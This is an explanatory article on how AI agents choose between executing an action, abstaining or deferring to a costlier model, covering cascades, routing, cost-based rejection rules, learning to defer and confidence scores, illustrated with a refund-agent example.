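# When an AI agent is unsure: acting, abstaining or deferring to a stronger model

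## What an agent can do when it is unsure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or moving money. The result of each action shapes the next one. Some of the actions the agent proposes will be wrong. When an error looks likely, the agent can execute the action anyway, abstain or defer. Abstaining means withholding the action and saying so, whether by refusing, stopping or asking the user a question. Deferring means letting a more capable and more expensive model decide. The cheap model that acts by default is called the small model, and the expensive one is called the large model. These names refer to cost and ability, and parameter count is a poor guide to either.

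An operator could avoid the choice by running the large model at every step. This would prevent many errors, but the operator would pay a high price for steps that the small model handles well.

### The agent loop

Most agents follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues set out in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a thought, a piece of reasoning in ordinary language, and then issues an action, such as a search. The environment returns an observation, such as the search results. All three join the context, the text that the model reads before its next move. A step is one proposed action and the observation it returns, and a run is the whole sequence of steps on one task. A thought changes only the context, so an agent can correct a bad one by writing more text. A mistaken action such as a bank transfer is harder to undo because it affects the outside world.

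A wrong answer to one question usually doesn't affect the next, but after a wrong action, an agent has to continue from whatever state the action left behind. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a simulated maze that steps onto a lava tile and immediately ruins the run. Small errors can also matter more in tool calls than in prose. A nearly correct sentence may still help its reader, but *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) points out that one wrong identifier or argument can make an entire run fail.

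Small error rates add up over a long run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, work out the case of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time. If steps fail independently and nothing repairs a failure, the agent completes about 90% of 10-step runs, 61% of 50-step runs and 37% of 100-step runs. Real runs break both assumptions, because one early misreading can spoil several later steps and agents retry failed calls, which helps.

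### A refund agent

One example is an agent that handles refunds for an online shop, based on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). τ-bench is a set of test tasks in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has tools that read and write the shop's database. It scores a run by comparing the final database with the single correct one and checking that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The shop's policy, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, requires the agent to authenticate the customer and to get an explicit yes before any consequential change. The agent must transfer the customer to a human if a request is outside what it can do.

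Suppose three customers write in. One wants to return a kettle. The order shows a single kettle, bought by card for $40, and the customer has confirmed the details. The small model proposes a $40 refund to that card, and the agent issues it.

Another customer wants a refund for "the lamp", but the account shows two lamps, bought in separate orders at different prices. The small model picks the more expensive one. The agent should abstain and ask which lamp the customer means. Calling the large model wouldn't help, because the records don't show which one it is.

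The last customer bought three items under a three-for-two offer, paid partly with a gift card, and wants to return one. The order and the policy determine the correct refund, but calculating it requires combining several rules. The small model proposes a figure with low confidence, so the agent defers to the large model, which calculates the refund from the same records.

The lamp and the gift card need different remedies, but a single uncertainty score may be equally high for both. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and look something up or defer when it lacks knowledge. A method that merges the two kinds of uncertainty into one score cannot identify the right response. The order in which a system tries its options also matters. Younesi's system, STEPGATE, can execute, check or retry with the small model, or escalate to the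 large one. It abstains or asks the user only if neither model's proposal passes a safety check. For the lamp, an agent following that order could call the large model before asking the user the question it should have asked first.

### Choosing a model before or after the attempt

Routing, in the narrow sense, means choosing a model based on the request, before any model has answered. In a cascade, the small model answers first, and the system calls the large model only if that answer looks unreliable. In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) show that routing depends on predicting how well a model will do on a request, while a cascade depends on judging the quality of an existing output.

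For example, a cascade's small model might produce a long answer in which it has only 30% confidence. The system now estimates the quality of that answer at 0.3 and the quality of the large model's answer at 0.6, with costs of 1 and 2. It values each option as quality minus λ times total cost, where λ sets how much quality is needed to justify each unit of cost. With λ = 0.1, stopping is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Continuing is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, because both models will have run at a total cost of 3, so the system calls the large model. With λ = 1, stopping is worth −0.7 and continuing −2.4, so the system keeps the small model's answer.

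In the refund example, a router that reads only the customer's opening message has no information about the gift card, which appears once the agent has looked up the order. A cascade can use both the order and the proposed refund, but the small model's attempt costs money even when the system discards it. If a small-model call costs 1 cent and a large-model call 10 cents, a cascade that defers a fraction d of its decisions costs 1 + 10d cents per decision on average. This is less than using the large model throughout only if d is below 90%. The two methods also combine well. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, find that production systems typically mix several strategies, for instance a classifier that picks the first model and a threshold that triggers escalation afterwards.

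### One step or the rest of the run

Here, "deferring" means that the large model takes one step and the small model then resumes, while "handing over" means that the large model takes the rest of the run. The literature often uses "handoff" for both. For the gift-card refund, deferring is enough, because the large model can compute the amount and the small model can continue the conversation. If the small model has misread the refund policy from the beginning, handing over makes more sense, because correcting one step leaves the misreading in the context. A router that picks the large model based on the opening message gives it the whole run.

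Younesi compared step-by-step escalation, using a method called STEPGATE, with a router that chooses a model at the start. The test used 100 multi-step office tasks averaging about four steps, and both models were very small by 2026 standards, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The small model alone completed 48% of the tasks and the large one alone 82%. With 30% of actions going to the large model, STEPGATE completed 69% and the router 57%, a 12-point gap (95% interval 2 to 22). Deciding at each step seems to have helped little by itself, since escalating steps at random reached 60%. Most of the gain would then come from the choice of steps, but 100 tasks are too few to confirm this, because the interval for STEPGATE's nine-point lead over random escalation runs from just below zero to almost 19.

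### Coverage, selective risk and cost

Coverage is the share of decisions on which a system acts instead of abstaining. Selective risk is the error rate among those decisions. If a system faces n decisions, acts on a of them and gets e of those wrong, its coverage is a/n and its selective risk is e/a. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) calls the two "antagonistic quantities". Ten invented refund decisions show the conflict.

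| Decision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's confidence | 98% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Small model right? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Large model right? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

At the same prices of 1 cent and 10 cents a call, five policies give these results:

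| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute everything | 100% | 30% | 10 cents |
| Abstain below 65% confidence | 70% | 14% | 10 cents |
| Abstain below 88% confidence | 40% | 0% | 10 cents |
| Defer below 65% confidence | 100% | 20% | 40 cents |
| Defer below 88% confidence | 100% | 10% | 70 cents |

Raising the abstention threshold from 65% to 88% removes the last error, but the agent then abstains on six refunds, including three that the small model had right. Deferral restores full coverage and costs four to seven times as much. It also brings decision 10, which both models get wrong, back into the count. Deferring below 65% therefore has a higher selective risk than abstaining below 65%, even though it serves three more customers and gets two of their cases right. A system can lower its selective risk by dropping hard cases, so the measure means little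 unless coverage is reported with it.

A better confidence score can help an agent act more often without making more errors. If the wrong refund in decision 5 had scored 45% instead of 85%, the 65% threshold would have allowed six refunds without an error. With a given score, though, reducing errors usually means acting less often. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measured this trade-off on a program that sorts photographs into ten categories. The program answered for 79% of the test images when the error rate was limited to 1%, and for 96% when the limit was 5%.

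### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two ways. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often actions succeed, so about 80% of the actions given 80% confidence succeed. Ranking ability means that right actions tend to score higher than wrong ones, whatever the actual numbers are. Ranking ability is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and one no better than chance gives 0.5. The small model's ten decisions contain 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong refund. The right one scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81.

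Suppose the score were 70% for every decision. Seven of the ten refunds are right, so the score would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless for choosing among them, with an AUROC of 0.5. Lin and colleagues note that this holds for any constant score equal to the overall success rate. Suppose instead that each confidence c became 0.9 + c/10, so that every score lay between 94% and 99.8%. The AUROC would still be 0.81 because the order would not change, but the scores would be far too confident, and an agent using a 65% threshold would issue all three wrong refunds.

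How much calibration matters depends on how the threshold is set. Geifman and El-Yaniv need the scores only to rank predictions by how likely they are to be correct, because they find the threshold by testing the scores on labelled examples. A designer who calculates the threshold from how serious each kind of error is needs the scores to be accurate probabilities. Younesi warns that a gate that ranks failures well but is badly calibrated can also exceed its limit on large-model calls.

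Calibrated confidence at each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run either. Lin and colleagues imagine an agent whose two steps both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% is right for each step, but multiplying the two gives 25% for a run that succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, 50% is still right for each step, but the run never succeeds.

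### A short history

The formal study of machines that may decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting doubtful cases, which amounts to declining when the expected loss from answering exceeds a set penalty for declining. Later work on selective prediction often replaced that penalty with a target error rate or a target coverage (the share of cases answered). Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of policy, which is to decline when the expected loss is above a cut-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the approach to deep neural networks in 2017. In the same year, *Predict Responsibly*, by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, proposed learning to defer, which takes into account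 that whoever receives the difficult case may also get it wrong.

In 2023, *FrugalGPT*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, applied cascades to commercial language models. On a set of financial headlines, the system asked the cheapest of three models first and moved to the next if a trained scorer rated the answer too low. This cost 80% less than sending everything to GPT-4, the most expensive of the three, and was slightly more accurate because the cheaper models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong. *FrugalGPT* treated each question separately, but *BudgetMLAgent* (2024) used a cascade across the steps of an agent's run. Under its fixed rules, the system called a more expensive model for a step if the cheaper one kept producing badly formatted output or repeating an action. In 2026, researchers began using estimates of uncertainty at each step to decide when to call the more expensive model.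 Piatrashyn and colleagues did so in April, using the probabilities that the small model assigns to its own words. *R2V Agent* followed in May with a separate verifier that scores candidate actions, and STEPGATE followed in October.

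## Working out the rule from the costs

The 65% and 88% thresholds in the refund example were arbitrary. An operator who can put a price on each outcome can calculate a threshold. The calculation is short when abstaining is the only alternative to acting. It takes more care when the alternative is calling a large model, which costs money and also makes mistakes.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right action costs nothing, a wrong one costs L, and abstaining costs a. If the small model's proposed action has probability p of being right, executing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Executing has a lower expected cost than abstaining when (1 − p)L < a, or equivalently when p > 1 − a/L. This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. If a wrong refund costs the shop $20, and abstaining costs $2 in staff time and customer patience, the agent should issue a refund only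 when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so an operator who can't put either in dollars can still set a threshold by estimating how many abstentions are as bad as one error. Conversely, anyone who sets a threshold of 65% is treating an abstention as 35% as bad as an error, which in this case puts its cost at $7.

Errors are rarely equally bad. Franc and colleagues state a rule for any table of losses, in which the agent finds the action with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss exceeds the cost of abstaining. An agent that is 85% sure of a refund, and would overpay by $5 if wrong, faces an expected loss of $0.75 and should go ahead. An agent that is 98% sure of an account number, and would lose $400 if wrong, faces an expected loss of $8 and should stop. The cost of abstaining can also vary, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*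 (2023) sets a separate threshold for each case. If an error costs $20, asking a customer who is still in the chat might cost $0.50, so the threshold is 97.5%. If the customer has left and a member of staff must telephone, abstaining might cost $6, and the threshold falls to 70%.

The agent doesn't need a precise probability for every action, but it does need to know whether the probability is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. A biased estimate, however, can put an action on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of object, which improved results on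 remote-sensing images. An agent could likewise have separate thresholds for refunds and address changes if its confidence is inflated for one and not the other.

### A fallback that can also be wrong

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for declining, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Madras and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong. A model that screens for melanoma is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its doubts. For illnesses that the doctor knows well, the model should pass cases on more readily than it would based on its own uncertainty alone. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer reduces to ordinary rejection, with a fixed penalty, if the fallback has the same expected loss on every case.

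Let q be the probability that the large model gets this decision right, and let k be the price of calling it. The small model has already made its proposal, so its cost no longer matters. Deferring costs (1 − q)L + k, which is less than the cost of executing, (1 − p)L, when q − p > k/L. If a call with the whole conversation as input costs $0.30 and an error costs $20, deferring is better when the large model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than 1.5 percentage points. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved the version with free calls, in which the best policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, added the price of the call.

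### Comparing the three options

With abstention at $2, the agent now has three costs to compare. Suppose first that the large model is right 95% of the time on every kind of case. Deferring costs $0.30 + 0.05 × $20 = $1.30, which is always less than abstaining, so the agent never abstains. It executes when (1 − p) × $20 is below $1.30, or when its confidence is above 93.5%. This threshold is higher than the earlier 90% because deferring is cheaper than abstaining.

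A large model's accuracy usually varies more than that from case to case. Suppose that, among the cases in doubt, the large model is right 99% of the time on 70% of them and 50% of the time on the rest, and that the small model can't tell which are which. The large model is then right 84.3% of the time on average, and deferring costs $0.30 + 0.157 × $20 = $3.44, so abstaining is better. But if the large model can also abstain, and does so on exactly the cases it would get right only half the time, deferring costs $0.30 for the call, $0.14 for the remaining errors and $0.60 for the abstentions. That comes to $1.04, which makes deferring the best option again.

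| Large model | Cost of deferring | Cost of abstaining | Execute above | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time on every case | $1.30 | $2.00 | 93.5% | defer |
| Right 99% on 70% of cases, 50% on the rest | $3.44 | $2.00 | 90% | abstain |
| The same, but it abstains on the hard 30% | $1.04 | $2.00 | 94.8% | defer |

Deferring costs $1.04 only if the large model recognises every hard case. If it recognises a fraction f of them and guesses at the rest, deferring costs $3.44 − $2.40f, which beats abstaining only when f is above 60%. Perfect accuracy on the easy cases would save only another $0.14. At these prices, an operator gains far more from a large model that reliably recognises hard cases than from one that is slightly more accurate.

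The same arithmetic applies to the refund agent's two difficult customers. If the records give no reason to prefer either lamp, the small model has a 50% chance of choosing the right one, so executing costs $10 on average. Deferring to a large model with the same 50% chance costs $10.30, while asking the customer costs $2. For the gift-card refund, the small model might have 60% confidence, so executing costs $8. Deferring to a large model that is right 99% of the time on such calculations costs $0.50, and asking the customer wouldn't help.

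The $2 cost of abstaining has to include the cost of whatever happens next. If a staff member takes over and gets 5% of these cases wrong, those errors add an average of $1 to the cost of abstaining.

### Why training can miss the best rule

The rule needs good estimates of p and q, which a system usually has to learn from examples. Training can't minimise the number of errors directly, because that number changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the model. Designers instead minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the best rule, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Some common choices aren't consistent, and consistent ones can still perform badly with limited data or a small model.

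One approach is to train the small model to be as accurate as possible, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and defer when the expert seems more likely to be right than the small model. This approach is statistically consistent, but the small model is trained without regard to which cases the expert will handle, so it may use its limited capacity on cases it will later pass on. Mozannar and Sontag tested this in 200 simulations with two groups of cases, an expert suited to one group, and a small model limited to straight decision boundaries. Training the small model and the deferral rule together gave an accuracy 6.4 percentage points higher than training them separately (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1).

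Another approach, which Mozannar and Sontag adapted from Madras and colleagues, averages the small model's loss and the expert's loss, weighted by the probability of deferring. This loss is not consistent. In a test on small photographs in ten categories, the system learned never to defer. The small model's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so deferring always looked worse.

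Mozannar and Sontag's loss treats "defer" as one more possible answer, which counts as correct whenever the expert is correct. Suppose the small model's two candidate answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the expert is right 90% of the time. The three probabilities add up to 1.9, so a perfectly trained system gives the options scores of 0.6/1.9, 0.4/1.9 and 0.9/1.9, or about 32%, 21% and 47%. "Defer" has the highest score exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the small model's top answer, which is the optimal rule when calls to the expert are free.

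On the same photographs, with only 2,000 training examples, this method reached 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for separately trained confidence scores. When the expert was a simulated human annotator with 95.2% accuracy, the method reached 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for the separate scores, but it deferred 48% of the images instead of 21%. The experiment put no price on deferral. At $0.30 a call and $20 an error, the extra calls would cost about $0.08 per image and the avoided errors would save $0.24, so the extra deferrals would be worthwhile. The advantage was much smaller on a set of offensive tweets, where the two methods scored 92.9% and 92.4% with an expert that was less accurate on some dialects.

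Putting a price on the call can also badly blur the training signal. In the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each option's weight is the worst option's cost minus its own. When the expert is wrong and the call also costs money, deferring is the worst option, so every wrong answer gets a small positive weight. With 1,000 possible answers and a call priced at 0.015 of an error, the 999 wrong answers have a combined weight of about 15, compared with 1.015 for the right one. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, review earlier findings that a price on deferral leaves the small model undertrained in this way, and prove that having several experts causes a related problem even when calls are free.

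Each additional expert adds to the total by which the scores are divided. In the example above, the 20-point gap between the small model's two answers shrinks to about 10.5 points with one expert and 5.4 with three, which makes the better answer harder to learn. Liu and colleagues showed this effect on a large image collection by adding experts who each specialised in five dog breeds. The experts became more capable as a group, but the small model and the whole system became less accurate. To counter this, they count at most one expert per training example, the highest-scoring of those who got it right.

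### When the small model's confidence is enough

Operators who rent their models usually can't retrain them and can only adjust the rule that chooses between them. The simplest rule ignores q and defers whenever the small model's confidence is below a threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that this rule is as good as the optimal one if ranking cases by the small model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the large model. This holds, for instance, if the large model is equally reliable on every case.

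It fails when, for example, a system has two refunds to decide and can call the large model for only one. On the first, the small model is right with probability 60% and the large model with probability 55%. On the second, the figures are 75% and 98%. If the system looks only at the small model's confidence, it calls the large model on the first refund and lowers the chance of a correct decision by five percentage points. The same call would have raised that chance by 23 points on the second.

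Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which this is likely to happen:

- The large model is a specialist. It may be excellent on some cases and worse than the small model on others, so low confidence in the small model is no reason to call it.
- The labels are noisy. If the recorded answer is partly random, both models do equally badly and the call is wasted, as with the ambiguous lamp.
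- The cases have changed since training. The small model's confidence may no longer match its accuracy, and the two models may cope with the change differently.

They tested each situation on image classifiers. For the specialist case, they trained the large model on every dog picture in a collection and varied the share of the other pictures it saw. When it saw all of them, the confidence rule was about as good as any alternative. When it saw only 4% or 2% of them, a rule that also used the large model's confidence did much better, because it deferred mainly the dog pictures. For label noise, they scrambled the labels of up to 25 of 100 categories. For the change in cases, they trained on data in which some categories had 500 pictures and others 50, then tested on equal numbers. The confidence rule did worse than the alternatives in both of these experiments.

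A rule that uses the large model's confidence has to call the large model first, so it can't save money in practice. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, to predict the large model's advantage from the small model's output alone. It recovered some of the lost accuracy in all three situations. Even at that size, it overfitted in one of the dog experiments, where the large model's errors were hard to predict. If the small model's output doesn't help predict where the large model fails, such a network can do no better than predict a constant error rate, which is equivalent to using the confidence rule.

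A poor deferral decision wastes more money when the expected costs of the two options are further apart. With a large model that is right 95% of the time, executing at 93% confidence instead of deferring wastes $0.10, while executing at 60% wastes $6.70. A rule that is slightly off near the threshold therefore wastes little, but one that is badly wrong about a whole category of cases can be expensive.

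### Choosing among several models

An operator often has more than two models and a monthly budget, but no agreed price for an error. Dekoninck and colleagues proved that the best router for an average budget still decides case by case, choosing the model with the highest value of quality minus λ times cost, the same value their cascade uses. The operator tunes λ until average spending meets the budget. When two models tie, the router may have to choose between them at random, in fixed proportions, to meet the budget exactly. If quality is the probability of being right and an error costs $20, setting λ to 1/20 gives the same choices as minimising expected cost. Abstaining at $2 then counts as an option with a fixed value of 0.9.

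They extend this to cascades by treating each possible sequence of calls as a single model. Its cost is the total cost of its calls, and its quality is the expected quality of the best answer among them. A system that evaluates only the next call would stop too early when the next model is poor value on a case but the one after it is excellent value.

A cascade has to run its models in a fixed order, but Dekoninck and colleagues' *cascade routing* can start with any model, skip some and return to a cheaper one later. Suppose two models have expected qualities of 0.5 and 0.8 and costs of 0.5 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the cheap model is worth 0.45, the expensive one 0.70 and both together 0.65, so the system starts with the expensive one. If the estimated quality of its answer turns out to be only 0.1, stopping is worth 0 and adding the cheap model is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, so the system runs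 the cheap model next. The number of possible combinations doubles with each extra model, but the system can discard any combination that would be worth more without one of its models, along with every larger combination that contains it.

An ordinary threshold cascade is optimal only when the estimated costs and qualities of the later models are the same for every case, so that only the current answer's score varies. This agrees with Jitkrittum and colleagues' finding that confidence is enough to decide when to defer if the large model is equally reliable on every case.

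The optimal rule's gain depends heavily on how accurate its estimates are. On RouterBench, a collection of questions with recorded answers from eleven models, Dekoninck and colleagues simulated estimates by adding noise to the true values. They scored each method by its average quality across a range of budgets. With little noise and all eleven models, cascade routing scored 87.3, against 84.4 for their best fixed-order cascade and 83.3 for routing. With a lot of noise, cascade routing scored 74.2, the fixed-order cascade 70.3 and routing 72.5.

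On SWE-Bench, a set of real software repairs, cascade routing with ten models scored 54.2, while routing scored 40.5 and a threshold cascade 38.5. The paper's own fixed-order cascade, which replaces the threshold, scored 53.2, so nearly all of the gain over the threshold cascade came from that change, and letting the order vary added little. However, the system judged each repair by running the benchmark's own tests, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. On question-answering tasks, where the estimates came from the models' word probabilities, cascade routing beat the other established methods by at most slightly more than one point.

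### Cascades that can abstain

In the third row of the cost table, the agent pays $0.30 to call the large model even when the large model then abstains. If the small model could identify those cases itself, it could abstain at once, and the average cost would fall from $1.04 to $0.95. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) presents cascades that work this way. Each model before the last has two confidence thresholds. It answers if its confidence is above the higher threshold, abstains for the whole cascade if its confidence is below the lower one, and otherwise passes the case to the next model.

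This arrangement makes sense only if the small model's hardest cases are also hard for the large model. Suppose the large model's probability of being right is 0.85 + 0.15p, so it rises with the small model's probability, p. At the prices above, abstaining is cheapest when p is below about 43%, deferring is cheapest from there to about 98%, and executing is cheapest above that. If the large model were right 95% of the time regardless of p, abstaining would never be cheapest.

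Zellinger and colleagues compared early abstention with a cascade in which only the last model may abstain. They used 16 pairs of models from 2024, including Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on six sets of tasks ranging from school mathematics to summarising news. They set the thresholds on about 300 examples per task and tested on about 1,000. Their measure of loss is the sum of errors, model cost and abstentions, each weighted by how much a user minds it, averaged over many possible users.

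Early abstention lowered this loss by 2.2% on average. Model cost fell by 13% and the error rate by 5%, while the share of abstentions rose by 4.1 percentage points. Some of the fall in errors therefore came from answering less often. The loss fell most on news summaries, by 7.3%, and rose by 2% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Results for individual pairs of models varied much more. With the smallest and largest Llama models, the loss on news summaries fell by 24%, but with GPT-4o and its smaller version, the loss on TriviaQA rose by 17%. The benefit was greatest for users who mind cost and don't much mind abstentions. This fits the refund example, where early abstention saves little because it avoids only the price of a call, which is small compared with the cost of an error.

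In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) describe a system in which a small model answers first, a large model answers if confidence in the small model's answer is low, and a human decides if either model's answer is too uncertain. Confidence is the estimated probability that an answer is right, and uncertainty is the margin of error around that estimate. They calculated both with a statistical model fitted to 100 examples.

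Chow's rule compares the probability that an answer is right with the cost of a human's time. Using the margin of error around that probability to decide when to abstain is a different criterion. If the system is quite sure that the large model's answer has a 50% chance of being right, the margin is narrow and the answer can go through, even though its expected loss is half that of an error. In practice, the margin tends to be widest for probabilities near 50%, so the two criteria will often agree.

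Fanconi and van der Schaar tested Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on two sets of school science questions and two of medical exam questions. They measured how much accuracy the cascade gained per extra unit of spending, compared with switching from the small model to the large one for every question. The large model can check the small model's answer for much less than it would cost to write its own, because reading text is cheaper than generating it. When the large model did the checking, through the probability it gave to "yes" when asked if the answer was right, the cascade gained 118% more accuracy per unit on the easier science questions and 38% more on the harder ones. On the two medical sets, the differences were +6% and −4%, with standard errors of over 9 points, so there was no measurable benefit. When the small model checked its own answers in the same way, the cascade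 did slightly worse than the simple switch on all four sets, though the differences were within the noise on most of them.

In a further experiment, the system adjusted its thresholds as it went along, using the correct answers it received whenever it abstained. Fanconi and van der Schaar priced an abstention at a tenth of an error, the same ratio as $2 to $20. On three of the four question sets, the cascade had a lower total cost over 1,000 questions than either model used alone with the option to abstain. On the fourth, one of the medical sets, it showed no clear gain. Because the system receives answers only when it abstains, it gets no correction when it is confident and wrong. The researchers also warn that some combinations of prices push the thresholds to an extreme, where the system uses one model for everything.

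All of these rules assume that decisions are independent and that an error costs the same wherever it occurs. In an agent's run, an early mistake can spoil later steps, so the $20 should be replaced by the expected damage to the rest of the run, which depends on the step and on whether the agent can still recover. The value of calling the large model depends on whether the call would change how the run ends.

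## Measuring confidence in an action

The cost rules all depend on p, the probability that the small model's proposed action is right. An operator can't observe p, so they have to estimate it from a signal of the model's confidence. The available signals depend on the operator's access to the model. A closed service may return only text, while others also return the probability of each word. If the model runs on the operator's own machines, they can also read its internal states.

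### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a number or a piece of one. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Let p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_T be the probabilities of the T tokens in a tool call. A single run of the model is enough to compute these scores:

- The sequence probability is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T. Its logarithm is the sum Σ log pₜ.
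- The length-normalised log-probability is that sum divided by the number of tokens, (1/T) Σ log pₜ. Researchers often report it as perplexity, exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ), which is 1 if the model is certain of every token and rises with doubt.
- The mean token entropy is (1/T) Σ Hₜ. The entropy Hₜ at one position is −Σ π log π, summed over the probabilities π of all the tokens the model could have written there. It is zero if one token has all the probability.

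Take the customer who wants a refund for "the lamp" but has bought two. The small model proposes refund(order=2, amount=45), which it writes as six tokens. For simplicity, suppose that the model gives probability to at most two candidates for each token.

| Token | refund | (order= | 2 | , amount= | 45 | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Entropy | 0.20 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

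The sequence probability is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.56. The log-probabilities add up to −0.58, or −0.097 per token, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.91 and a perplexity of 1.10. The mean entropy is 0.16. With the 90% threshold from Chow's rule, the agent would issue the refund if it used 0.91 as its confidence and abstain if it used 0.56.

Length distorts these scores in opposite directions. Suppose the tool also requires a currency and a reason code, which add 14 tokens that the model writes with certainty. The model is still just as unsure which lamp to choose, and the sequence probability is still 0.56. But the typical token probability rises to 0.97 and the mean entropy falls to 0.05, because the averages now include many easy tokens. If each extra token instead has a probability of 0.99, because the model could have used another kind of quotation mark, the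 sequence probability falls to 0.49, even though none of those alternatives would change the refund.

Tool calls contain a lot of such fixed text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) found an average token probability of 0.97 in tool calls, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions. In a typical wrong call, fewer than five tokens were uncertain, including those that caused the error. Averaging over the whole call hides these tokens, so the per-token average was badly overconfident. Scoring only the tokens that carry meaning, such as the function's name and argument values, reduced the calibration error of the summed log-probability from 0.147 to 0.091, but the improvement in ranking was too small to be statistically reliable. With the same filtering, the probability of the least likely token had a calibration error of 0.053.

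Length can also make a poor signal look good in a test. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that AUROC is skewed when both the confidence score and the method of marking answers depend on length. If the marking method favours short answers, any score that falls with length will get a higher AUROC, even if it contains no other information. Dividing by length doesn't fully solve the problem. According to *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), sequence-level scores remain poorly calibrated even after normalisation.

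Entropy is harder to obtain than the probabilities of the chosen tokens because it requires the whole distribution at each position. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that the software running the model supplies those probabilities with almost no extra computation, while entropy needs an extra pass or a much larger output. On tool calls from failed runs, the average token probability tracked exact entropy closely (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.84), so it can often be used in place of entropy. A system can compute the same scores on the reasoning before the call instead of on the call itself, and *ReDAct* tests this choice.

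### Asking the model

An operator with access only to text can ask the model how likely its action is to succeed, which adds about one line of output per step. The answers tend to be too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports results from asking agents for a probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, even though the agent had less information. The difference wasn't always significant. Calibration was best when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs in the work. An agent may be inclined to defend a task it has just finished, and asking it to find faults could counteract that.

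A related method, P(True), shows the model its own proposal, asks whether the proposal is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True". It needs token probabilities and a short extra call. Ye and colleagues found that it tended to be underconfident on tool calls, whereas a model's stated confidence is usually too high.

### Comparing several attempts

Another option is to have the model propose the action several times, with some randomness, and measure how often the proposals agree. If six of ten attempts at the lamp refund choose order 2 and four choose order 1, the agreement is 60%. Semantic entropy uses the whole distribution. It groups attempts that mean the same thing and computes −Σ s log s, where s is each group's share, which gives 0.67 here. If three of the six attempts for order 2 listed the amount first, a program that compared the raw text would find groups of three,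 three and four. The agreement would fall to 40% and the entropy would rise to 1.09, although the model's uncertainty about which order to refund would be the same.

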